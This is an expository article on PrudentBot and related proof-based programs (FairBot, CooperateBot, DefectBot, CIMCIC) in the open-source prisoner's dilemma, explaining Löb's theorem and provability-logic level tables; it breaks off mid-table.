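# PrudentBot and the exploitation of unconditional cooperators in the open-source prisoner's dilemma

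## The game, the simplest programs and the logic they use

PrudentBot is a computer program for playing the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two players who would both gain from cooperating but who each have a reason to defect. It plays the open-source version, in which each player submits a program and the two programs read each other's source code before they move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced PrudentBot to repair a weakness in FairBot, an earlier program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, although defecting against them would score higher. PrudentBot defects against those programs and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

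### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the player on the left and the second is the opponent's.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

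Game theorists label the four payoffs T (3, for defecting on a cooperator), R (2, for mutual cooperation), P (1, for mutual defection) and S (0, for cooperating with a defector, often called the sucker's payoff). An outcome such as (D,C) lists the first player's move and then the opponent's. Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating (3 instead of 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects). If both players defect for this reason, they end at (D,D) with one point each, although (C,C) would have given them two each. The game is played only once, so neither player can reward or punish the other in a later round.

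Some theorists have resisted this conclusion. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should manage to cooperate, and J. V. Howard later spelled out the reasoning. Both players are in the same position and think in the same way, so they will choose the same move, and (C,C) is better for both than (D,D). Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Barasz and colleagues concede that it is controversial, which is understandable, since nothing in the rules ties one player's move to the other's.

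An exchange of source code creates a tie of that kind. Player 1 writes a program A and player 2 writes a program B. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns C or D. A(B) stands for A's move against B, and the table above gives the players' points for each pair of moves A(B) and B(A). The economist Ken Binmore considered such an exchange in 1987 and still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. He also wrote that rational behaviour should "include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents", which is close to the complaint about FairBot that later led to PrudentBot.

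Each player now chooses a program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

### Three simple programs

CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, whatever program they face. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, since no program can score more than one point against DefectBot. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when the programs can read each other's source code, and the question is whether this exchange also makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

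R. Preston McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 each found the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison through quining, a standard technique that lets a program reconstruct its own full text and handle it as data. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls this copy-matching program CliqueBot, and notes that Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

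*Loebian cooperation version 2*, a 2012 draft by the Google engineer Vladimir Slepnev, gives a short proof that two copies of the copy-matching program, A, form an equilibrium. A cooperates with itself, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program B, the texts differ, so A defects and the player who switched gets 1 or 0. Both are worse than 2, so neither player gains by switching.

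Here is what the three programs earn against one another.

| Points for the program on the left | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against the copy-matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-matching program | 3 | 1 | 2 |

One program exploits another when it defects and the other cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D, which means that X never receives the payoff of 0. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates. The copy-matching program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. CooperateBot always cooperates, so any program that defects against it exploits it.

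In the first column of the table, DefectBot and the copy-matching program both score three points against CooperateBot, so exploiting an unconditional cooperator is easy. It is harder to do this and still cooperate with a wide range of other programs, and the copy-matching program does badly at that. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another, working separately, writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules express the same idea, but their texts differ, so both programs defect and get one point each. An extra space has the same effect, and so does an added comment, even though it doesn't change how the program runs.

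Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree to submit the same program. Those who can't could give their program a list of acceptable opponents, but they would have to work out every program worth cooperating with before the game starts. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of copy-matching programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It can do this by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, just as a person can prove that a piece of code always returns an even number without trying every input. The program doesn't have to run its opponent, which avoids the infinite regress that occurs when two programs each begin by running the other. A program that can actually be run has to limit the length of the proofs it considers. Barasz and colleagues ignore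 this limit because the theory is much simpler without it, and assume that a program finds a proof whenever one exists.

### What a program can prove

Every proof is relative to a system of axioms, which here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs because both are texts, and one can code texts as numbers. Under such a coding, "proof number n proves sentence number m" is a statement about two numbers that a mechanical calculation can check. The box notation □X abbreviates the sentence, built from this relation, that means "X is provable in PA".

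□X is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not be able to prove, whereas the fact that PA proves X is something we observe about PA from outside. If PA proves X, then it also proves □X, because it can check the proof. But PA does not in general prove □X → X, "if X is provable, then X is true", and Löb's theorem explains why.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* places this question at the start of one of the subject's two historical strands. Martin Löb answered it in 1955 by proving more generally that if PA proves □A → A for some sentence A, then PA proves A. Henkin's sentence satisfies this condition by construction, so it is provable.

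The proof has the same structure as an old joke, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* tells about Santa Claus. The joke uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it asserts holds and its "if" part is satisfied, so Santa Claus exists. This proves "if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. This argument can't be carried out in PA, because PA cannot express "true" for its own sentences, but PA can express "provable".

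Suppose PA proves □A → A, and let S be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to □S → A. If S had a proof, that proof could be checked in PA, so PA would prove □S as well as S, and therefore A. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → □A. Combined with □A → A, this gives □S → A, which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, so it also proves □S, and A follows.

Löb's theorem also applies when A is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses this. In classical logic, "not X" is equivalent to "X implies a falsehood", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the condition in Löb's theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. Kurt Gödel had reached this result by another route in 1931.

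Many people find Löb's theorem hard to accept at first. *Intuitive cooperation*, which retells the 2014 paper as a story about a small-town tournament, explains the theorem through a shady watch salesman. A salesman who says "if I tell you my watches are genuine, then they are" will also tell you that they are genuine. One reader objected that a sensible person would never assert that 2 + 2 = 3, and could therefore safely promise "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then it is". A person can promise this, but PA cannot prove the equivalent statement about its own proofs, because in classical logic a single contradiction yields a proof of every sentence. To prove that it never proves 2 + 2 = 3, PA would have to prove that it never proves a contradiction, which it cannot do.

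Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA as true of the whole numbers also accepts that PA is consistent, and can add this claim, ¬□⊥, as an axiom. The resulting system, PA+1, cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding the statement that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and so on.

DefectBot shows why these extra axioms matter in a game between programs. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, since its code does nothing else. But PA cannot prove that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would exist if and only if PA contained a contradiction, so saying that there is none is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent, which PA+1 proves and PA does not. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction essential, and PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

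The same point caused much of the confusion in the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post in which Slepnev first tried out cooperation by proof. He argued briefly that his program would defect against a rock that always defects, because its proof checker is correct and so it will never find a proof that the rock matches its own cooperation. Readers wondered why the program could not find this argument itself. It could not because the argument assumes that the checker is correct, and the program has no proof of that.

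### Settling a match with a table

There is a mechanical method for finding out how two such programs will play without writing out proofs in PA. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on a variant of FairBot, compares it to working out a truth table. The rows of the table are called levels and numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each row records which sentences are true at that level. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives the rule for the box: □X is true at a level if X is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □X is true there for every X, even a contradiction. Everything outside a box follows ordinary logic within its own level.

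Take a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that DefectBot cooperates.

| Level | DefectBot cooperates | It is provable that DefectBot cooperates | The program's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | C |
| 1 | false | false | D |
| 2 | false | false | D |

DefectBot's column is false at every level, meaning that it never cooperates. At level 0 its cooperation still counts as provable, because there is no lower level to check, so the program cooperates. From level 1 upward, there is a lower level where DefectBot does not cooperate, so its cooperation is not provable and the program defects. The real outcome is the one that holds from some level upward, which here is defection.

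Level 0 represents the possibility, which PA cannot rule out, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In the example, the program's cooperation is equivalent to the sentence □⊥. Arbital's *Modal combat* reaches the same sentence for FairBot against DefectBot, and adds that it is false and that PA+1 disproves it. PA proves the sentences of this kind that are true at every level in the table, and PA+1 proves those that are true at every level from 1 upward. The program defects at every level except 0, so PA+1 can prove that it defects and PA cannot. When a program's rule mentions provability in PA+1, the entry in its column is true if the sentence holds at all lower levels except 0.

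The method also works when each program's action depends on what can be proved about the other, which seemed to threaten an endless regress. A box depends only on the rows above it in the table, so we can fill in level 0, then use it to fill in level 1, and so on, without circularity. Henkin's sentence, which is true exactly when it is provable, is a simple example. At level 0 it counts as provable, so it is true. At level 1 it counts as provable because it was true at level 0, so it is true again. The same reasoning makes it true at every later level, which agrees with Löb's proof that the sentence is provable.

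*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* contains a short proof that a program's move eventually stops changing. Once X has failed at some level, □X is false at every higher level, so a boxed sentence can switch only once, from true to false. Each program combines a finite number of boxed sentences, so its move stays the same after the last of them has switched.

### Where PrudentBot came from

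In a 2010 post, Slepnev posed a puzzle about two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that both will make the same move. He thought they would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the logic for only four days. The program is a close forerunner of FairBot, which looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

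The next steps came from a loose group of mathematicians and programmers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history drawn from conversations with the participants, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire worked through 2012 on a more elaborate program called Masquerade. In August Slepnev showed him that Löb's theorem made it fail, and in September LaVictoire repaired it by having it move between formal systems of different strength. He explained Masquerade at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. During the workshop Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software that works out matches automatically, and near the end Paul Christiano devised PrudentBot. LaVictoire posted a draft of the paper that June. In December Benja Fallenstein found that the draft did not properly prove that the moves of two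 such programs depend only on their logical descriptions, and supplied the missing argument. The revised paper appeared in January 2014.

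## FairBot against CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Its code contains a single test.

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA has a proof that X(FairBot) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The test mentions FairBot itself, which quining makes possible, as it did for the copy-matching program. Let P stand for "FairBot cooperates with X" and Q for "X cooperates with FairBot". The rule is then P ↔ □Q, which PA proves for every opponent X because it follows directly from the code. A runnable FairBot defects if it finds no proof within some length k. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this version DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and other authors call it DupocBot.

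FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates, so X does cooperate, and the outcome (C,D) never occurs. The same argument holds if FairBot only searches for proofs up to a length limit, since any proof it finds is still a proof in PA. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the argument for DupocBot in the proof-checking language Lean.

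Consistent axioms alone would not protect FairBot from exploitation. If PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent is also consistent, because PA cannot refute the added axiom, but that axiom is false. Suppose the opponent is the program from the previous section that cooperates if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. This program defects, but its cooperation is equivalent to □⊥, the false axiom. A FairBot that searched for proofs in the extended system would find a "proof" that its opponent cooperates, and would get the sucker's payoff of 0.

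### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other does. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect. Most reasoned that the proof would have to show that one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end.

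Löb's theorem shows that they were wrong. Suppose two people write FairBot separately, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A. This is what the two programs' code does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
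3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) explains line 4: if there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates. If the two programs are exact copies, A and B are the same sentence and line 1 already has the form that Löb's theorem requires, which gives a shorter proof. Barasz and colleagues include this proof too, but they regard the programs being identical as an accident, and the longer proof doesn't require it. The two FairBots don't need the same axioms either. If one uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems contain PA and the proof requires nothing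 more.

Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection looks just as coherent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch and colleagues also study the reverse program, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument with C and D exchanged, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot. In the table of levels, both matches behave like Henkin's sentence: at level 0, each program makes the move that requires a proof, and it therefore makes the same move at every later level.

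Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that two FairBots are also in equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate back, so a player who switches to another program can't get more than the 2 points that both players already get.

### The match with CooperateBot

FairBot's match with CooperateBot needs neither Löb's theorem nor any reasoning about circular proofs.

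1. CooperateBot's code returns C on every input.
2. PA therefore proves that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot.
3. FairBot finds this proof and returns C.
4. The outcome is (C,C), and each player gets 2.

If FairBot had returned D, CooperateBot would still have returned C, and FairBot would have earned 3 points (T) instead of 2 (R). Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot "wastes utility" here. FairBot earns as much as any program could against DefectBot (1 point) and against another FairBot (2 points), but against CooperateBot it earns less than DefectBot, which doesn't examine its opponent.

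The lost point doesn't disturb the equilibrium between two FairBots, because neither player there has submitted CooperateBot. It matters to a player who has to choose a program without knowing what the others will submit, and who thinks that some of them may cooperate unconditionally. (Whether one should want the extra point is a moral question, and a separate one.)

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot also cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough, without writing out the proof that DupocBot finds. Their proof system, PA with names for the two moves, proves that, for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k). That proof has some fixed length N. Applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many symbols as it takes to write k down, and this number grows far more slowly than k. The proof therefore fits within the limit once k passes some threshold, though the argument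 does not determine the threshold.

If k is less than the length of the sentence "CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)", no proof of that sentence can fit within k, so DupocBot defects and earns 3. But it also defects against its own copy for the same reason, so shortening the search does not fix DupocBot.

### Making cooperation conditional

FairBot's test establishes that the opponent will cooperate, but not that this cooperation depends on FairBot's own move. The obvious fix is to add a condition to the test, as Critch and colleagues do with CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent"). CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With P now standing for the program's own cooperation and Q for its opponent's, the rule is P ↔ □(P → Q).

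CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it cooperates, then by soundness its cooperation does imply its opponent's, so its opponent cooperates too. Critch and colleagues show, again by a version of Löb's theorem, that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to get stuck because each is ready to cooperate if that would bring about the other's cooperation, but neither has a reason to begin. They also show that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

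CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot. In classical logic, P → Q holds whenever Q does. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so it also proves "if CIMCIC cooperates, CooperateBot cooperates". It proves "if CIMCIC defects, CooperateBot cooperates" too, but CIMCIC's rule ignores this second sentence. The outcome is (C,C), which Duclaux and colleagues have checked in Lean. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* likewise warns, about its own variant of FairBot, that this kind of "implies" does not express real dependence.

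A stricter test would require both directions, so that the opponent cooperates if the program does and defects if the program does. This is the "same move" condition from Slepnev's 2010 puzzle, and its rule is P ↔ □(P ↔ Q). CooperateBot looks certain to fail this test, since it would go on cooperating with a program that defects. But consider what happens to the rule when the opponent is CooperateBot:

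1. P ↔ □(P ↔ Q). This is the program's rule.
2. PA proves Q, so PA also proves that "P ↔ Q" is equivalent to P.
3. P ↔ □P. This replaces "P ↔ Q" in line 1 by P.
4. P. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Line 3 amounts to "I cooperate if and only if it is provable that I cooperate", which is Henkin's sentence again, so the program cooperates and gets 2. The two moves match only because the program itself cooperates. If it had defected, the moves would have differed and it would have gotten 3.

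Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID defects against every program if its proof-search limit is large enough, correcting the outcome of (C,C) that Critch and colleagues had given for DIMCID against CooperateBot. The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore prove that sentence and make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect. DIMCID earns 3 against CooperateBot because it behaves exactly like DefectBot.

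Another repair works against CooperateBot but fails against FairBot. The program defects if it can prove that the outcome will be (D,C), and otherwise applies FairBot's test. Against CooperateBot, a proof that the program defects would also prove the outcome (D,C), which would make the program defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect and gets 3.

| Level | Repaired program's move | FairBot's move |
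|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | D |

At level 0 every search succeeds, so the repaired program defects and FairBot cooperates. Because the outcome (D,C) holds at level 0, it is provable at level 1, and the repaired program defects again. FairBot also defects at level 1, because the program's cooperation is not provable. From level 2 upward, neither (D,C) nor FairBot's cooperation is provable, so both programs keep defecting. They get 1 point each, whereas two FairBots would get 2 each. Two copies of the repaired program also defect against each other.

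These failures have a common cause. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent of rank 0, one that considers only how its opponent plays against it, provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

### Several conditions, one program

Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC and Slepnev's program are both equivalent to FairBot. CIMCIC therefore cooperates with no more opponents than FairBot does, even though, as Oesterheld points out, it searches for a proof of a weaker claim. A program built on a condition named after James Payor is also equivalent to FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates".

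The proof uses a standard theorem that Barasz and colleagues also rely on. If P appears only inside boxes in its rule, any two sentences that provably satisfy the rule are provably equivalent. So to show that a program is equivalent to FairBot, it is enough to substitute FairBot's condition, □Q, for P in the program's rule and check that the result is provable.

| Program | Its rule | The rule with □Q in place of P |
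|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC | P ↔ □(P → Q) | □Q ↔ □(□Q → Q) |
| Slepnev's program | P ↔ □(P ↔ Q) | □Q ↔ □(□Q ↔ Q) |
| Payor's program | P ↔ □(□P → Q) | □Q ↔ □(□□Q → Q) |

All three equivalences hold from left to right because if PA proves Q, it also proves □Q, and the sentence inside each box on the right follows. From right to left, the first row is Löb's theorem, stated as a sentence that PA can prove. In the second row, □Q ↔ Q includes □Q → Q, so Löb's theorem applies again. In the third, PA proves □Q → □□Q, which together with □□Q → Q gives □Q → Q, so Löb's theorem applies there too.

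*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented Payor's condition as a different way to define a FairBot. A follow-up post in July 2026, "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", corrected this.

The programs are equivalent in the sense that they provably make the same moves, but their source code differs, and an opponent can react to the difference. DupocTrollBot, one of the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues matched against one another, defects against DupocBot and cooperates with all the others, including CIMCIC. A limit on proof length can also lead the programs to make different moves, since one may need a longer proof than another.

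In 2026, participants in an online forum asked whether there is really only one FairBot. More exactly, is every modal agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy equivalent to FairBot? The answer is yes for rules of depth 1, in which no box stands inside another. Such a rule can combine only three boxed sentences: □Q, □¬Q and □⊥. At level 0 all three are true. At any higher level □⊥ is false, and at most one of the other two is true. A rule therefore has to settle the program's move in just four cases:

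- at level 0;
- above level 0, when the opponent's cooperation is provable;
- above level 0, when its defection is provable;
- above level 0, when neither is provable.

An unexploitable program must defect in the third case, because DefectBot belongs there. It must also defect in the fourth, because some programs defect although PA cannot prove that they do, such as the one whose cooperation is equivalent to □⊥. The other two choices are free, so there are four such programs. One is DefectBot. Another cooperates only at level 0, so its real move is always to defect. A third is like FairBot except that it defects at level 0. It defects against its own copy at every level, because cooperation that fails at level 0 is not provable at any later level. The last is FairBot, the only one that cooperates with its copy.

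A program can nest one provability condition inside another by requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation. Such a program is unexploitable, cooperates with its own copy and is not equivalent to FairBot, but it still cooperates with CooperateBot.

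## PrudentBot and its test against DefectBot

PrudentBot applies FairBot's test and also checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and FairBot does not, so the second check separates two opponents that FairBot's test treats alike. Barasz and colleagues define the program as follows.

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA has a proof that X(PrudentBot) = C
       and PA+1 has a proof that X(DefectBot) = D:
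        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The names "cooperation test" and "DefectBot test" will keep the two conditions apart.

PrudentBot uses the same cooperation test as FairBot, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is. Adding another condition cannot undo this, because it only removes cases in which PrudentBot cooperates.

The DefectBot test checks whether the opponent's cooperation depends on anything. It does so indirectly. PrudentBot does not ask what its opponent would do if PrudentBot itself defected, which is the question that tripped up CIMCIC and Slepnev's program. It asks what the opponent does against another program, one that certainly defects. (By the theorem about agents of rank 0, no modal agent can defect against CooperateBot and provably cooperate with FairBot without asking about some third program.)

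As a formula, let P stand for "PrudentBot cooperates with X", Q for "X cooperates with PrudentBot" and R for "X cooperates with DefectBot". PrudentBot's rule is then

P ↔ □Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬R).

The second box expresses provability in PA+1 without a new symbol. Since PA+1 adds only the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, it proves ¬R exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then ¬R". In a table of levels, the DefectBot test succeeds at a given level if X defects against DefectBot at every lower level except 0.

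PrudentBot has rank 1, and DefectBot, which refers to no third program, has rank 0. A modal agent may refer only to third programs of lower rank than its own. This restriction prevents loops in which programs refer to each other's matches. It also means that one can always work out the side match against DefectBot before filling in the main table.

### The matches with CooperateBot and DefectBot

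CooperateBot passes the cooperation test, since PA can prove from its code that it returns C. But it also returns C against DefectBot, and since PA+1 is sound, it cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore fails the DefectBot test, and PrudentBot defects. The outcome is (D,C), which gives PrudentBot 3 points, while FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot.

| Level | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
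|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | true | false | D | C |
| 3 | true | false | D | C |

The DefectBot test still succeeds at level 1 because provability in PA+1 skips level 0, the only lower level. It fails from level 2 on because it then covers level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is therefore equivalent to □□⊥, "PA proves that PA is inconsistent". That sentence is false, but refuting it requires PA+2.

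DefectBot passes the DefectBot test, because it defects against every program, including a copy of itself. It fails the cooperation test, because PA has no proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore defects, as does DefectBot, and each gets 1 point.

| Level | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
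| 2 | false | true | D | D |

PrudentBot's column against DefectBot is the same as FairBot's, with C at level 0 and D from level 1 upward. So PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not. When two PrudentBots play each other, each searches for this PA+1 proof about the other.

### The matches with FairBot and with itself

The proof that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate first disposes of the DefectBot test and then reuses the argument for two FairBots.

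1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which happens only if PA is inconsistent.
2. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
3. PA can check that proof. It therefore proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test.
4. What remains of PrudentBot's rule is the cooperation test. PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates if and only if FairBot's cooperation is provable.
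5. By FairBot's own rule, it cooperates if and only if PrudentBot's cooperation is provable.
6. Lines 4 and 5 form the same circle as two FairBots, and Löb's theorem gives (C,C).

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | DefectBot test | PrudentBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | true | C | C |

FairBot plays C at level 0 in the side match against DefectBot, but this doesn't affect PrudentBot's decision because the DefectBot test skips that level. The same table applies to PrudentBot's matches with CIMCIC, Slepnev's program and Payor's program, since their rules are equivalent to FairBot's. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with all three.

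When PrudentBot plays another PrudentBot, each must prove that the other defects against DefectBot. The earlier analysis of PrudentBot's match against DefectBot showed that this is provable in PA+1. With this condition met, each program cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other cooperates, so Löb's theorem applies again.

| Level | PrudentBot against DefectBot | DefectBot test | First PrudentBot | Second PrudentBot |
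|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | true | C | C |

PrudentBots cooperate with each other even when they are written in different programming languages, because the moves of modal agents depend only on their formulas. Two PrudentBots are in equilibrium for the same reason that two FairBots are.

The main theorem about PrudentBot in the 2014 paper covers its unexploitability and its matches with CooperateBot, FairBot and itself. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Barasz and Herreshoff's program for working out matches confirmed the paper's examples. Deciding which formulas provability logic proves is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is hard for long formulas, but the formulas for these agents are short. Duclaux and colleagues mention a second check from 2026, in which Berns formalized the paper's modal agents in Lean.

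### Why the DefectBot test needs PA+1

PrudentBot runs its two similar proof searches in different systems of axioms because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after searching for a proof and finding none. PA cannot prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency, but PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom. Duclaux and colleagues give this as the reason for using PA+1, and find that programs with a limit on proof length have the same difficulty but no stronger system to use.

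By contrast, if FairBot's search finds a proof and FairBot cooperates, PA can verify that proof, so the cooperation test needs only PA.

Suppose the programmer overlooks this and runs both tests in PA. The table below shows how this PA-only variant plays against FairBot.

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | DefectBot test in PA | PA-only variant | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
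| 1 | D | false | D | C |
| 2 | D | false | D | D |
| 3 | D | false | D | D |

The test in PA no longer skips level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails at level 1 and every later level. The variant therefore defects from level 1 on, FairBot defects from level 2 on, and the outcome is (D,D).

The variant also fails to cooperate with a copy of itself, because its cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, as PrudentBot's is, and PA cannot refute □⊥.

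| Level | Variant against DefectBot | DefectBot test in PA | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | false | D | D |
| 2 | D | false | D | D |

Barasz and colleagues warn that such a variant would lose the ability to cooperate with itself. It would also defect against every other modal agent. At level 0 every box is true, so a modal agent makes the same move at that level against every opponent. To pass the variant's cooperation test above level 0, an opponent must play C at level 0 against the variant. To pass the DefectBot test in PA, it must play D at level 0 against DefectBot. No modal agent can do both, because the two moves would have to differ. The variant can still cooperate with programs outside this class, such as one that defects if its opponent's text is DefectBot's and otherwise cooperates, because PA can verify both moves from the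 code.

The assumption that PA is consistent also has to go in the right place. It is tempting to leave the test in PA and reason, from outside, that PA is consistent anyway. That would amount to the condition

¬□⊥ → □¬R,

The condition "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot" leaves the consistency assumption outside the box, so PA can't use it in the proof. FairBot fails this condition at every level from 1 upward, because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot's rule is □(¬□⊥ → ¬R), where R means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This puts the assumption inside the box, where PA can use it in the proof.

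In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, its author ran into this difficulty while trying to build a PrudentBot from Payor's condition. Showing that a FairBot defects against DefectBot had required a consistency assumption, which surprised the author. Showing that the new program cooperates with a FairBot required the same assumption inside the hypothetical match that the program considers before it moves, because assuming consistency only in the actual match was not enough. The author took this as an intuition for why the 2014 paper checks something in PA+1.

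### An opponent that PrudentBot wrongly rejects

PA+1 suffices for FairBot and for PrudentBot itself, but not for every program that defects against DefectBot. The simplest counterexample is the program from the end of the previous section that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is called "the □□ program" here, after its rule, P ↔ □□Q.

In the discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?*, a commenter uses PrudentBot to distinguish the □□ program from FairBot. The □□ program cooperates with DefectBot only if □□⊥ is true, meaning that PA proves its own inconsistency. Since PA is sound, it doesn't prove this, and the program defects against DefectBot. The comparison depends on which system can prove that the program defects.

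PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, the negation of its extra axiom. The sentence ¬□□⊥, "PA does not prove □⊥", therefore means that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot searches PA+1 for a proof that the □□ program defects against DefectBot. This claim is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, so PrudentBot finds no proof and defects.

| Level | □□ program against DefectBot | DefectBot test | PrudentBot | □□ program |
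|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
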